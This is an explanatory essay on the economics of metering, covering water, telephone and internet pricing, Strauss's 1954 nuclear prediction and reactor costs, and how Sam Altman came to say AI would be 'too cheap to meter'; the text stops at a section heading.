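# Sam Altman's March 2026 remarks on AI "too cheap to meter"

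## What a meter is for and when a service can do without one

On 11 March 2026, at BlackRock's Infrastructure Summit in Washington, D.C., Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". About ninety seconds later, according to the transcript in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he described a future in which people buy intelligence from OpenAI "on a meter".

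Altman used "intelligence" to mean the output of AI models such as those behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat application. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, used the phrase "too cheap to meter" about electricity in 1954. Whether Altman's two statements conflict depends on what a meter does for the buyers and sellers of a service, and on which of its several meanings the phrase has here.

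### What AI companies sell

A language model takes in and produces text in units called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its developer first trains it by running a very large number of specialised chips over a body of data for weeks or months. This produces what Altman calls "a file of numbers". Using the file to answer a request is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the processing capacity of chips in data centres.

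Developers who build their own products on these models mostly pay by the token. In late 2026 OpenAI charged them $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for a model it listed as "chat-latest", and less for input its systems had recently processed. Under its *ChatGPT rate card* for business customers, OpenAI multiplies each count of tokens by its rate and adds the results. At the "chat-latest" prices, a request with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 tokens of output costs 2.5 cents, with 1 cent for the input and 1.5 cents for the output. LLM Reference, a catalogue of models, lists the more powerful GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, so the same request to that model costs 4.5 cents.

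Consumers rarely see tokens. They use similar models through chat applications, which either charge a flat monthly fee, usually with some limit on use, or are free and supported by advertising.

These prices reflect two kinds of cost. Training a model and building a data centre are fixed costs, which stay the same whether the model answers one question or a billion. The marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, which for inference is mostly electricity and chip time. A user who uses the model less saves the supplier electricity but doesn't reduce the fixed costs. To break even, the supplier must therefore charge more per token than the marginal cost or cover the difference with other revenue, such as subscriptions or advertising.

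### Three meanings of "too cheap to meter"

Read literally, "too cheap to meter" means no billing by quantity. The customer pays a flat fee, or nothing, however much she uses. A service can be billed this way without being cheap. Irish households, for example, are not billed for water by quantity, and the reason is political. *The effects of the universal metering programme on water consumption* (Ornaghi and Tonin, 2019) describes how Ireland's national water company set out in 2013 to install about 1.4 million household meters, met strong local opposition and stopped in early 2016 after installing about 900,000. Parliament then voted to fund water from general taxation.

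People also use the phrase for *a bill too small to notice*. The seller may still run a meter, but the charges are too low to change anyone's behaviour. A tiny unit price doesn't guarantee this, because the bill also depends on how much people use. New York City charged $11.63 per hundred cubic feet for water and sewerage in fiscal year 2024, or about 1.6 cents a gallon. Nobody hesitates over a glass of water at that price, but the typical single-family home's annual bill was $1,088, which is enough for homeowners to notice, according to Paige (2024), in *New York City's Water And Sewer System*, a study for the city's Independent Budget Office.

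*No rationing* means that everybody can have as much as they want, without caps, queues or a price that shuts some people out. This is close to what Altman calls "abundance of intelligence". A flat fee does not guarantee it. Andrew Odlyzko's *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet* gives the example of the internet provider America Online (AOL), whose customers hated paying by the hour. AOL gave them a flat rate in October 1996, and average use rose from 14 minutes a day in the third quarter of 1996 to 40 minutes a year later. The network could not carry the load, so for some months access was rationed by busy signals even though AOL no longer billed by the hour. Subscribers who could not log in sued, and AOL had to stop recruiting customers while it built more capacity.

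### The metering test

When is a seller right to do without a meter? Suppose that a user consumes q0 units a month when extra use is free, and q1 units when each one carries a price equal to its marginal cost, c. When use is free she carries on until one more unit is worth nothing to her. When she pays c she stops at the unit that is worth exactly c. The units in between are therefore worth something between c and zero to her, about half of c on average, and each of them costs c to supply. The flat fee wastes the difference:

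waste ≈ ½ × c × (q0 − q1)

A service can do without a meter when metering costs more than the benefit it brings. *The Welfare Economics of Optional Water Metering* (Cowan, 2010) adds that a meter is worth more where demand responds more strongly to price. If people use the same amount with or without a meter, it achieves nothing.

Water economists have applied the test for decades. In *On Turvey's Benefit-Cost "Short-Cut"*, Hanke (1982) takes the value of the resources the utility saves when use falls and subtracts the value consumers lose, with each lost unit valued at the midpoint between the old price (zero) and the new one. He then subtracts the cost of the meter, of reading it and of sending the bills. For Perth, Australia, he concludes that the benefits of metering every connection would have exceeded the costs in 1976–77.

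Ornaghi and Tonin had far more data, covering more than 150,000 customers of Southern Water, an English utility that began compulsory metering in 2010. A simple outdoor meter cost about £36 a year, including reading, billing and installation spread over 15 years. At a marginal cost of about a third of a penny per litre, a household had to cut its use by about 60 litres a day to justify that expense. The average household cut it by 89 litres, or 22%, so the programme as a whole was worth its cost. But the median household saved only about 56 litres, so more than half were not worth metering. The true share may be even higher, because Ornaghi and Tonin used the market price as a stand-in for marginal cost, which probably overstates it.

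In the same study, households that would pay less under a meter without changing their use cut their consumption by only 24 litres a day, while those that would pay more cut it by 194. This is a problem for any seller that lets customers choose between a flat fee and a meter, because the heavy users who would cut back most have a financial reason to stay on the flat fee.

Two examples with invented figures show how much the test's result can vary for AI. In the first, a person uses a chatbot at a marginal cost of $0.001 a query. She makes 500 queries a month when they are free and 300 when she pays $0.001 for each. The waste from a flat fee is ½ × $0.001 × 200, or $0.10 a month. For comparison, Southern Water's actual costs for reading, billing and customer service alone came to about £1.30 a month per metered household. A meter seems unlikely to save more than it costs here.

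Suppose a user runs AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks through many calls to a model, and each run has a marginal cost of $2 for the provider. He launches 400 runs a month when they are free and 50 when he pays $2 for each. Free runs therefore waste ½ × $2 × 350, or $350 a month, which is more than any plausible billing system would cost. The provider would spend $800 a month on serving him under a flat fee, compared with $100 with a meter. It would be consistent for the same company to sell chat for a flat fee and agents by the run.

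### Where the test can mislead

The factor of one half assumes linear demand, where use falls by the same amount for each equal step up in price. Real users may not behave like that. In INDEX, an experiment on home internet access, 56 participants had a free week and downloaded an average of 193 megabytes each. For the next six weeks they paid between 0.1 and 20 cents a megabyte, and even low prices greatly reduced use. The experiment does not settle why. One explanation is that most of the free downloads were worth almost nothing to the participants, in which case the waste from free use approaches c × (q0 − q1), twice what the formula gives. Odlyzko prefers a psychological explanation, because the drop was larger than ordinary economics would predict for low-value use. If people were partly avoiding the meter itself, then some of the downloads they gave up were worth having, and the formula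 overstates the waste.

The formula also uses a constant marginal cost. Water costs more to supply at peak times, so Hanke treated summer and winter water in Perth as separate goods. AI use also has peaks, and a query may not cost the same in a quiet hour as in a busy one.

For AI, the most important assumption is that there is spare capacity. While chips stand idle, one more query costs little beyond electricity. Once every chip is busy, one more query displaces somebody else's, and its cost is whatever that other query was worth. Over a longer period, its cost is a share of the next data centre. So c can jump even if the price of electricity doesn't change. The waste from a flat fee then grows more than in proportion to c, because a metered price would have risen with c and deterred more use. When there are no spare chips, a seller with a flat fee has to ration use with caps or queues,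 while a seller with a meter can raise the price, and then, as Altman told the summit, the supply "kind of goes to rich people".

The test also assumes that the metered price equals marginal cost. A seller that recovers its fixed costs through the unit price charges more than that, so its customers forgo units that were worth more to them than they cost to supply. With linear demand, Hanke's arithmetic implies that a price above twice the marginal cost does more harm than free use would, even if the meter itself costs nothing. A flat fee can also do harm, by keeping out people who want only a little. For AI, software can easily count tokens, so the expense of the device and the meter reader, which is large for water, almost disappears. The remaining considerations are the effect of the price on use and the customer's dislike of a running bill.

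### New York's water

New York City could once do without water meters on many properties, but later it needed them. Before 1986 only commercial and industrial properties had meters, according to City Journal's *How to Keep New York's Water Running*. *Two Decades Later, City's Water Metering Still Not Universal* (Arinsburg, 2009) explains that other owners paid a "frontage" charge based on the building's size and its number of sinks, showers, tubs and toilets. This was reasonable when the reservoirs were full. About 95% of the supply reaches buildings by gravity, according to the New York City Department of Environmental Protection's *Water Conservation Program* (2011), so delivering one more gallon takes hardly any power.

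By the mid-1970s the spare capacity had run out, and the city was repeatedly drawing more than the safe yield of its supply. State studies in the early 1980s put its use almost 25% above what the reservoirs and tunnels could reliably provide, according to CNYC's *Water Meters* (1999), an article from an association of housing cooperatives and condominiums. The state's environmental regulator took legal action, which ended in a consent order requiring meters in every property. A 1985 city law had already made them compulsory in new and renovated buildings, and a universal programme followed in 1988. Delivering a gallon cost no more than before, but the marginal cost of water was now much higher because each extra gallon brought the city closer to paying for new reservoirs and treatment plants.

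The Environmental Protection Agency credits the meters, which cost $150 million, with saving more than 200 million gallons a day. That is about a fifth of a cent for each gallon saved in a single year. Water use per person fell from 195 gallons a day in 1991 to 167 in 1998, but the meters can't explain the whole drop because the city was also repairing leaks and replacing 1.3 million toilets in those years. By 2020 the city billed 96% of its property lots by meter.

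The water system still had fixed costs after metering began. Paige points out that when the whole city saves water, the cost of running the system falls by less than consumption does, so the rate per gallon has to rise.

Some owners never wanted a meter. In 2009, about 8,600 customers were paying double their frontage bill to avoid one, though Arinsburg presumes that most of them still paid less than they would have with a meter. Owners of larger apartment buildings can choose a flat rate, which was $1,052.29 per apartment in 2020. Of comparable metered buildings, 82% paid less than that per apartment. Paige suggests that some landlords knowingly pay extra for a predictable bill, but she also says that buildings on the flat rate may use more water, and the city's billing data are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

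### Why customers like flat fees

Telephone companies have better evidence on this because they ran experiments. By the 1970s, most American households had paid a flat monthly fee for unlimited local calls for over half a century, with exceptions such as New York City and Chicago. A telephone line costs much the same whether or not anybody is talking on it, so there was never a strong case for metering calls outside busy hours. The Bell System, which then ran most of the country's telephones, still offered customers a choice between flat and metered plans as a trial. Most kept the flat fee, including a majority, typically over 60%, of those who made almost no calls and had the most to gain from switching. Some states later barred telephone companies from withdrawing flat rates.

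Odlyzko summarises the three main reasons the investigators found. Customers wanted insurance against a sudden large bill, overestimated how much they used the telephone, and disliked having to decide whether each call was worth the money. Odlyzko thinks insurance mattered most.

Train, McFadden and Ben-Akiva (1987), in *The Demand for Local Telephone Service*, modelled how households choose between flat and measured service and how they then use the telephone. Households on measured service made moderately fewer calls when the charge per call rose. Higher usage charges brought the company almost no extra revenue, because so many households already paid the flat fee or switched to it. Heavy callers save money by switching, so this result alone doesn't prove that people irrationally prefer flat fees. But Schuster and Spann (2024) count the study among those that document a "flat-rate bias",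 in which people choose a flat fee even though paying by the unit would have cost them less.

Home internet service is also a natural candidate for flat pricing. Odlyzko argues that once a cable or telephone-line connection is permanently on, extra traffic can cost the provider almost nothing. The provider may even earn more from a flat fee. In his illustration, a customer values ten websites at between $0.40 and $4.00 a month each, $22 in all, and downloads the same amount from every one. A price per megabyte can earn the provider at most $12 a month from her, because a price high enough to earn much from her favourite sites stops her using the others. A flat fee of $22 would earn the full amount. This works only if the extra traffic costs almost nothing to carry and the provider correctly guesses the most she will pay, since she would not subscribe at $25.

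Lambrecht and Skiera (2006), in *Paying too much and being happy about it*, studied customers of an internet provider that offered a small allowance, a larger allowance and an unlimited flat rate. The figures below appear in a talk they prepared a year earlier, *Flat-Rate versus Pay-per-Use Pricing* (Skiera and Lambrecht, 2005). Among 10,882 customers over three months, 28% of those on the flat rate would have paid less on a smaller plan, as would 48% of those on the larger allowance. Only about 6% of those on the smallest plan would have saved by moving up. Customers whose plan was too large paid on average about twice what they needed to.

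A survey of some of the customers helped explain why. Those on too large a plan were more likely to want insurance against a varying bill and to overestimate their heaviest month. They also enjoyed the internet less when they could feel the cost rising, which Lambrecht and Skiera call the taxi meter effect. The effort of comparing plans made no measurable difference. Customers who overpaid for a flat fee were no more likely to leave the provider, while customers who lost money on too small a plan often cancelled. So a seller has good commercial reasons to offer a flat fee even where a meter would reduce waste.

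The bias is not universal. In one of Skiera and Lambrecht's telephone data sets, only 6% to 12% of flat-rate customers would have saved by paying per call, while 62% to 67% of pay-per-use customers would have saved with the flat rate. The bias also extends to business buyers. *Purchasing professionals and the flat-rate bias* (Kienzler and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with people who buy services for companies, in which experienced buyers tended to prefer flat rates even where paying by use was cheaper. In the metering test, this dislike of paying by use counts against metering. For the invented chat user, a dislike worth a few cents a month is enough to justify doing without a meter, but the agent user would have to value a predictable bill at $350 a month.

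## Lewis Strauss's 1954 prediction and what became of it

Lewis Strauss made his prediction to the National Association of Science Writers at a dinner in New York on 16 September 1954. Five Nobel laureates were among the guests. Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government agency that built US nuclear weapons and was also supposed to find peaceful uses for the atom. No commercial nuclear power plant was running in the United States at the time.

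Strauss was a banker. According to *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 4*, Power Magazine's extract from a book by Kennedy Maize, he had hoped to study physics, but a recession led him to work as a traveling shoe salesman for his family's business, and he later made a fortune on Wall Street. Maize calls Strauss's view of the atom's future optimistic, "even romantic". President Eisenhower made Strauss chairman of the AEC in 1953. That December, Eisenhower told the United Nations that peaceful atomic power was "no dream of the future".

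University of Michigan researchers surveyed public attitudes in 1953 and concluded that atomic energy had not caught most people's imagination. Private utilities burned cheap coal and had little interest in reactors. The government was trying to change that. On 30 August 1954, Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act that opened the field to private companies. A week later, on Labor Day, work began on a commercial-size reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, as the Federation of American Scientists reported that autumn. Strauss spoke to the science writers ten days after work began.

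### What Strauss said

Thomas Wellock, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inherited the AEC's regulatory work, recounts the speech in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. Strauss told his audience that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions", but that "as a person" he had no such inhibition and would make a few.

Strauss led up to the prediction by quoting Lawrence Hafstad, the head of reactor development at the AEC, who expected industrial atomic power in 5 to 15 years, "depending on the vigor of the development effort". Strauss then listed results of "15 short years" of nuclear science, including the transmutation of elements, "unlimited power" and the use of tracer atoms to study living cells. He thought it reasonable to expect that "our children" would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes. He also expected them to know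 of great famines only from history, to travel at great speed and with little danger over and under the seas and through the air, and to live far longer as scientists came to understand ageing. He called this "the forecast for an age of peace".

The fifteen years Strauss mentioned were probably those before 1954, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. Terzic (2018), in *Is power ever too cheap to meter?*, puts the cheap electricity before the fifteen years when quoting the passage, so Strauss seems to be setting a deadline. Strauss set no deadline beyond the lifetime of "our children", and he didn't name a price or a source of power.

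Several days later, reporters on the radio programme Meet the Press asked Strauss about the quotation and about the prospects for "commercial power from atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. He replied that he expected his children and grandchildren to have power "too cheap to be metered", and said that this was already true of water. Strauss, who died in 1974, said the day might be "close at hand" and added, "I hope to live to see it."

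Terzic, a fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, points out that Strauss was a New Yorker and would have known that homes there had no water meters. Their owners still paid for water, so by analogy, electricity too cheap to meter would be sold for a flat fee, not given away.

### Fission or fusion

Strauss didn't name a source of power, so people later disagreed about which one he meant. Commercial nuclear plants work by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. Fusion, the joining of light atoms such as hydrogen, powers the sun and the hydrogen bomb, but in 1954 nobody knew how to run a power plant on it. If Strauss meant fusion, the cost of the fission reactors that utilities later built doesn't show whether he was right.

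The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, argued in a 1980 article that Strauss had meant fusion. In 1954 the AEC had a secret fusion programme, Project Sherwood, which Strauss championed but could not mention in public. The Forum said he had therefore left out the source of power on purpose, and cited the opinions of his son, former AEC staff and a biographer. It added that Strauss knew nuclear power would not be economical for some years, and that he may have expected his vision to come true only for his "children's, children's, children". Others in the industry took up this account, including Donald Hintz, the chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, who repeated it at a conference in 2003.

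Wellock searched Strauss's papers at the Herbert Hoover Presidential Library and found no evidence that he meant fusion. AEC staff had suggested topics for the speech from the fission programme and the politics around it, including the new Atomic Energy Act, the Shippingport plant and the medical use of isotopes made in reactors. In the speech, Strauss discussed the discovery of fission, the uses of its products and whether fission power could pay, but did not hint at a new source of energy. Just before giving his own forecast, he quoted one by Hafstad, who was in charge of fission reactors.

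Classified subjects came up while Strauss was preparing, so secrecy is a less likely explanation for the absence of fusion from the staff's suggestions. In a classified memo of 3 September, Corbin Allardice (1954), who had drafted some remarks for Strauss, proposed that he tell the science writers about radioactive fallout from hydrogen bombs. Allardice discussed what the CIA knew of Soviet planning, and he had asked a physicist whether the disclosure would help the Russians. He did not mention fusion power. This is only one memo, but it fits Wellock's account.

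The radio broadcast is better evidence of what Strauss meant. The reporters asked about atomic piles, which meant fission, and he answered with the same phrase and said the day might be close. He was much less hopeful about fusion. When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he said there had been no breakthroughs and called fusion power a "very long range" prospect, stressing the "very". He may have been more hopeful a year earlier, but nothing in his papers suggests it. The testimony that he meant fusion dates from 26 years after the speech, when the phrase had come to embarrass people who admired him.

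Wellock also notes that in the years after the speech, neither the public nor the power industry doubted that Strauss had meant fission. Terzic, who defends the prediction on other grounds, agrees that Strauss meant fission. So Strauss was almost certainly talking about the kind of reactor that utilities were about to build. But Wellock accepts the industry's defenders' claim that Strauss was speaking for himself.

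### What the industry expected

The AEC's own forecasts were much more modest. Earlier in 1954 it had told Congress that the cost of reactors might fall to about that of conventional power plants. In a 1995 decision excerpted in Public Utilities Fortnightly, Connecticut's utility regulator reviewed the technical studies of the period and found the same expectation. Utilities also hoped to sell the government the plutonium their reactors would produce, which the AEC needed for weapons. James Ramey, a former AEC commissioner, later said that "nobody took Strauss' statement very seriously". Wellock thinks Ramey was probably right.

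William Laurence, a Pulitzer Prize-winning science reporter at the New York Times, heard the speech and took the prediction seriously. He used the phrase "too cheap to meter" prominently in articles and a book, and wrote that nuclear fuel would probably become so cheap within a decade that only hydroelectric power, which needs no fuel, could compete.

Utilities were unhappy with the prediction because they had to explain their bills to customers. Some officials politely called Strauss too optimistic. The trade magazine Electrical World called the idea a "delusion" that would make utilities' costs harder to explain. Its editors wrote that, in the meantime, utilities would welcome many more customers "with a meter in each and every one". The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea "a myth", because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill.

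A made-up bill makes the Cleveland argument easy to check. The generating costs below are 2008 estimates by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) for new coal and nuclear plants, in 2006 dollars. The $80 for everything else is invented and makes generation about 40% of the coal customer's bill, the share Terzic assumes for a 1950s utility.

| Monthly bill for 1,000 kWh | Coal | Nuclear | Nuclear with free fuel |
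|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | $16 | $8 | $0 |
| Building and running the plant, apart from fuel | $39 | $64 | $64 |
| Wires, billing and other costs | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Total | $135 | $152 | $144 |

Free uranium takes $8 off the nuclear customer's bill, or about 5%. Even then she pays more than the coal customer, because the plant costs more to build. Giving the coal customer free coal would save him $16, or 12%. The proportions in 1954 were different, but free fuel could never save a customer more than the fuel share of the bill, and Laurence's forecast was only about fuel. (CBO's ranking depends on climate policy. With a cap that held carbon dioxide emissions at their 2008 level, coal power would cost about $80 per 1,000 kWh to generate, against $72 for nuclear.)

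The argument refutes the idea that bills would become too small to notice, but not the literal claim that electricity would be too cheap to be worth metering. Terzic uses much the same arithmetic to defend Strauss. He assumes that fuel and other variable costs were 4% to 5% of the cost of generating nuclear power in 1957, which makes them 1.6% to 2% of a customer's bill. If metering also costs about 2% of the bill, the utility spends as much on metering as it could save on fuel if the customer used no electricity, so it has little reason to meter. Terzic quotes experts who complained in 1917 that reading and maintaining meters made it prohibitively expensive to serve small customers.

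All of Terzic's percentages are assumptions, and in CBO's later figures, fuel alone is 11% of the cost of nuclear generation. His reasoning still passes the metering test if another kilowatt-hour costs the utility almost nothing, but that cost depends on the price of the next power plant.

### What reactors cost to build

Shippingport began sending power to the grid in December 1957, when utilities were still investing in reactors mainly as an experiment. In a piece reprinted in Broadcasting Telecasting (1958), the columnist Raymond Moley wrote that utilities might recoup their "unprofitable outlays" in later years, and that nobody yet knew which type of reactor would prove best.

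For a while, the optimists seemed to be right that nuclear power would succeed commercially. Costs fell during the 1950s and 1960s as companies built the early demonstration reactors, according to the Cato Institute. When several large orders arrived within a few months, Time wrote that physicists and businessmen had been promising cheap nuclear electricity since Hiroshima, with "overly optimistic" estimates, but that the industry had now turned the corner. By February 1968, nuclear plants made up nearly half of the new generating capacity that US utilities were ordering, according to Scientific American's *The Arrival of Nuclear Power*.

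CBO compared what utilities expected to pay with what they paid for 75 reactors that they started after 1965 and finished by 1986. The figures are "overnight" costs in 2006 dollars per kilowatt of capacity, which leave out interest as if the builders had finished the plant in a single night.

| Construction began | Reactors | Expected cost | Actual cost | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $612 | $1,279 | 109% |
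| 1968–69 | 26 | $741 | $2,180 | 194% |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $829 | $2,889 | 248% |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $1,220 | $3,882 | 218% |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $1,263 | $4,817 | 281% |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $1,630 | $4,377 | 169% |
| All | 75 | $938 | $2,959 | 207% |

Utilities raised their cost estimates, but too late. In 1974–75 they expected to pay about what the reactors of 1966–67 had actually cost, and they ended up paying almost four times as much. Reactors took many years to build, so utilities had to commit to new ones before they knew what the previous ones would cost.

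The table also leaves out plants that utilities abandoned, so it understates the cost of the whole programme. In the mid-1980s, Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* listed plants that utilities had abandoned in a single year in Indiana, Ohio, Texas and Washington state.

Delay was one suspected cause of the rise in costs, since a company pays interest on a half-built reactor for years before the reactor earns anything. The Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, tested this explanation in *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986). Including interest, the cost per kilowatt rose from about $700 for reactors started in 1966–67 to about $3,100 for those started in 1974–75, in 1982 dollars. Larger amounts of land, labour, materials and equipment per plant accounted for about three quarters of the increase. Interest, rising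 prices and longer construction accounted for the rest, and their share might have been larger if interest rates had not been below inflation for much of the 1970s.

EIA found that plants that took longer to build used more labour and materials. It treated a long construction period as a sign of other problems rather than as the cause. These problems, which it could not measure directly, included design changes, safety equipment that regulators required partway through and low productivity on site. Bigger reactors were cheaper per kilowatt for a given construction time, but they took so much longer to build that the saving disappeared. Utilities that managed their own construction had lower costs and got better with practice.

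The American Enterprise Institute's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* argues that the rise in US reactor costs was a policy choice, because some other countries built reactors without a similar increase. The Cato Institute says costs rose in Western Europe too, but neither account suggests that reactors have to become more expensive over time.

The most recent American example is the expansion of Plant Vogtle in Georgia, where construction of Units 3 and 4 began in 2009. The plan was to spend $14 billion and start the reactors in 2016 and 2017, according to EIA's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024). Unit 3 entered service in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024, and Georgia Power, the utility in charge, put the final cost at more than $30 billion. Utilities in South Carolina stopped building two reactors of the same design in 2017.

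Vogtle's total cost depends on what is counted. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Fox News, calculated that the owners would spend $31 billion. Westinghouse, the original contractor, had also paid them $3.7 billion to leave the project, bringing the total to nearly $35 billion. S&P Global (2024) explains that the plant's owners have different financing costs, and that witnesses before the state's regulator gave estimates of $32 billion to $35 billion or higher. By any of these estimates, the reactors cost more than twice what the owners had planned.

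### Why nuclear electricity stayed on the meter

A utility does not need meters just because its fixed costs are large. In principle, it could divide the cost of a reactor among its customers, as New York once did with its reservoirs.

The trouble starts with the size of the charge. To repay the cost of a plant over n years, with a yearly return of r to the people who financed it, a utility must collect:

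yearly charge = cost × r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Vogtle's two new reactors cost $31 billion, or about $13,900 per kilowatt of capacity. CBO assumed that investors would want a return of 10% above inflation and that a plant would run for 40 years. To repay construction on those terms, each kilowatt must bring in about $1,420 a year. A reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7,900 kWh a year per kilowatt, so construction adds about 18 cents to the cost of each kWh. With a return of 5%, it still adds about 10 cents. CBO estimated the cost of fuel at 0.8 cents per kWh.

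These rough figures leave out taxes and operating costs, and they are not what Georgia's customers pay. For a household that uses 900 kWh a month, they come to about $90 to $160 a month before the cost of fuel or wires. If the utility charged this as a flat fee, a pensioner in one room would pay as much as a family in a large air-conditioned house. New York's frontage charge was a crude estimate of how much water people used. Electric utilities didn't need to estimate use because their customers already had meters, and a charge per kilowatt-hour splits the fixed cost roughly according to use.

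A flat fee would also have encouraged people to use more electricity, and a utility has to build enough plants to meet peak demand. Suppose the nuclear customer in the bill above would use another 500 kWh a month if the extra were free. If the extra electricity costs only its fuel, or 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the waste is about $2 a month by the metering test, and a meter that costs 2% of her bill, or about $3, isn't worth having. If the utility has to build new reactors to supply her, each extra kilowatt-hour costs 7.2 cents, and the waste is $18. (For simplicity, her extra use is the same in both cases.) Electricity used at night, when plants have spare capacity, might cost little more than its fuel, but a flat fee gives her no reason to wait until then.

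Terzic's defence of Strauss fails here, because a low fuel cost makes metering pointless only while there are more reactors than people need.

The prediction also faced a difficulty unrelated to the cost of reactors, because a household cannot buy only the nuclear part of the grid's electricity. Reactors produced nearly 19% of US electricity in 2023, by EIA's count, while natural gas plants produced 43%. When people switch on more appliances, the extra power often comes from a plant that burns more fuel. CBO put the fuel for a gas plant at 4 cents per kWh, five times the figure for nuclear.

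Better management seems unlikely to have made Strauss right. CBO calculated that if construction cost half as much as it expected, or about $1,200 per kilowatt, nuclear electricity would still cost 4.8 cents per kWh to generate, six times the cost of the fuel. That construction cost is slightly lower than that of the cheapest group in the table, the reactors of 1966–67. By the mid-1980s France and Belgium got about half of their electricity from reactors, and households there still paid by the kilowatt-hour.

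In Georgia the fixed cost went into the price of electricity. S&P Global reports that the recovery plan charged Georgia Power's customers $7.56 billion and raised retail rates by $729 million a year once Unit 4 was running. That did not cover the company's whole share of the cost, which it had expected to exceed $10 billion. At a ceremony in May 2024, Jennifer Granholm, the US energy secretary, called the effort a down payment on 80 years of clean power, according to another S&P Global report. If the reactors last that long, their owners may run them for decades after repaying the construction cost, and the electricity could then be very cheap to produce, but customers in the 2020s have to pay for the construction first.

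### How the phrase became a byword

In 2003, Hintz said the nuclear industry had been "plagued since the early days by the unfortunate quote". According to Wellock, critics used "too cheap to meter" as shorthand for impossibly optimistic promises. Maize titled his critical history of the atomic age *Too Dumb to Meter*, a play on the phrase that he could expect readers to recognize. He grants that reactors for commercial electricity had "considerable value", but says they never came close to being too cheap to meter.

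People later retold Strauss's prediction as a promise by the nuclear industry. Terzic writes that opponents of nuclear power often remind people that its proponents "once promised" electricity too cheap to meter. Atomic Insights' *Too Cheap to Meter*, by an advocate of nuclear power, compares this retelling to the children's game of telephone, in which a message changes as it is passed along. The comparison is partly fair, because the AEC had told Congress to expect ordinary prices and the utilities had rejected the phrase when it was new.

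But Strauss ran the agency that was promoting nuclear power, and he repeated the prediction on the radio when he could have softened it. Wellock suggests that he may have believed he could step out of his role for a few minutes and that "history would note the difference". Listeners had little reason to separate the private citizen from the chairman, particularly on atomic energy. The utilities never offered free or unmetered power, but they gave customers and regulators a cost estimate for each new reactor, and on average the reactors cost about three times as much. People who remembered those estimates would have found it easy to believe that the industry had also promised electricity too cheap to meter.

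The rest of Strauss's forecast has proved more accurate, though hardly anyone quotes it. Terzic points out that famines of the kind people knew in 1954 have passed, that people travel faster and farther, and that their health is generally better. He ends his 2018 article by suggesting that solar and wind power, which need no fuel, might also be candidates for "too cheap to meter", and asks who will make that claim.

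## How Altman came to use the phrase, 2021 to February 2026

Altman had been predicting for about three years that AI would make things cheap when he borrowed Strauss's phrase. In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he wrote that the price of many kinds of labour would "fall toward zero" once powerful enough AI joined the workforce. The title refers to a decades-long pattern in which computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price at the same pace. At that rate, a $400,000 house would cost about $390 after 20 years.

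He argued that labour is the main cost at many stages of the supply chain. If robots build a house from materials they dig up and refine on site, using solar power, the house costs little more than renting the robots. If other robots made those robots, the rent is low too. Altman specified that the house stands "on land you already own", because robots can't make land. He did not expect everyone to benefit automatically, and proposed taxing companies and land to share out the wealth.

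Altman's 2021 argument was about what AI would do to other prices, but by the following year he was also talking about the price of AI itself. In *AI for the Next Era*, an August 2022 interview with the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, he described people who accepted that language models would bring "the marginal cost of intelligence very low" but doubted that AI would ever discover anything new. He thought they were wrong about the discoveries but apparently agreed with them about the cost. According to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Video Highlight's summary of the interview, he expected the marginal costs of both intelligence and energy to fall rapidly towards zero.

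He had a financial interest in the energy half of that forecast as an investor in Helion, a company trying to build fusion power plants. In his July 2022 blog post *Helion Needs You*, he said the company's goal was clean, continuous power at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour.

### Borrowing the phrase in 2024

Altman used "too cheap to meter" on the All-In podcast in May 2024, in an exchange quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. He had just said he was sad that OpenAI could not yet offer models at the level of GPT-4, then its best, to free ChatGPT users. The interviewer suggested that expense was the reason, and Altman agreed that it was "very expensive". He added that he didn't know when "we get to intelligence too cheap to meter", but believed it was possible for "a pretty high level of intelligence".

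This seems to be the earliest traceable use of the phrase for AI by anyone. Someone else may well have used it earlier, since the expression was 70 years old and people in technology already applied it to other things. Some Slashdot readers recognised it. One commented that people had said this about nuclear power too, and added, "I'm not waiting for that to happen, either." Another said telephone companies had once made the same promise, and a third replied that his telephone service was unmetered except for very long-distance calls.

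On the same podcast Altman suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everybody would get a share of a future model's computing capacity to use, resell or donate to cancer research. This is hard to reconcile with AI "too cheap to meter", because it is a way to share out something scarce. Nobody could resell part of a share without measuring it, and nobody would buy it if AI were so cheap that measuring it was pointless.

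On 13 May, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and Altman wrote on his blog that "the best model in the world" was now free in ChatGPT, without advertisements. He added that OpenAI was a business and would "find plenty of things to charge for", which would help pay for the free service.

In July Altman used the phrase to promote GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model. His post announcing it began "towards intelligence too cheap to meter" and gave the prices. Developers paid 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* (2024), so a request with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output cost 0.06 cents. OpenAI said the price per token was 99% lower than that of text-davinci-003, a less capable model from 2022.

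"Towards" was a fair description, because Altman gave no date and could cite a price that had fallen. That price was still metered by the token, so he evidently meant that the bill would be too small to notice, not that usage would go unmetered.

### From a direction to a forecast

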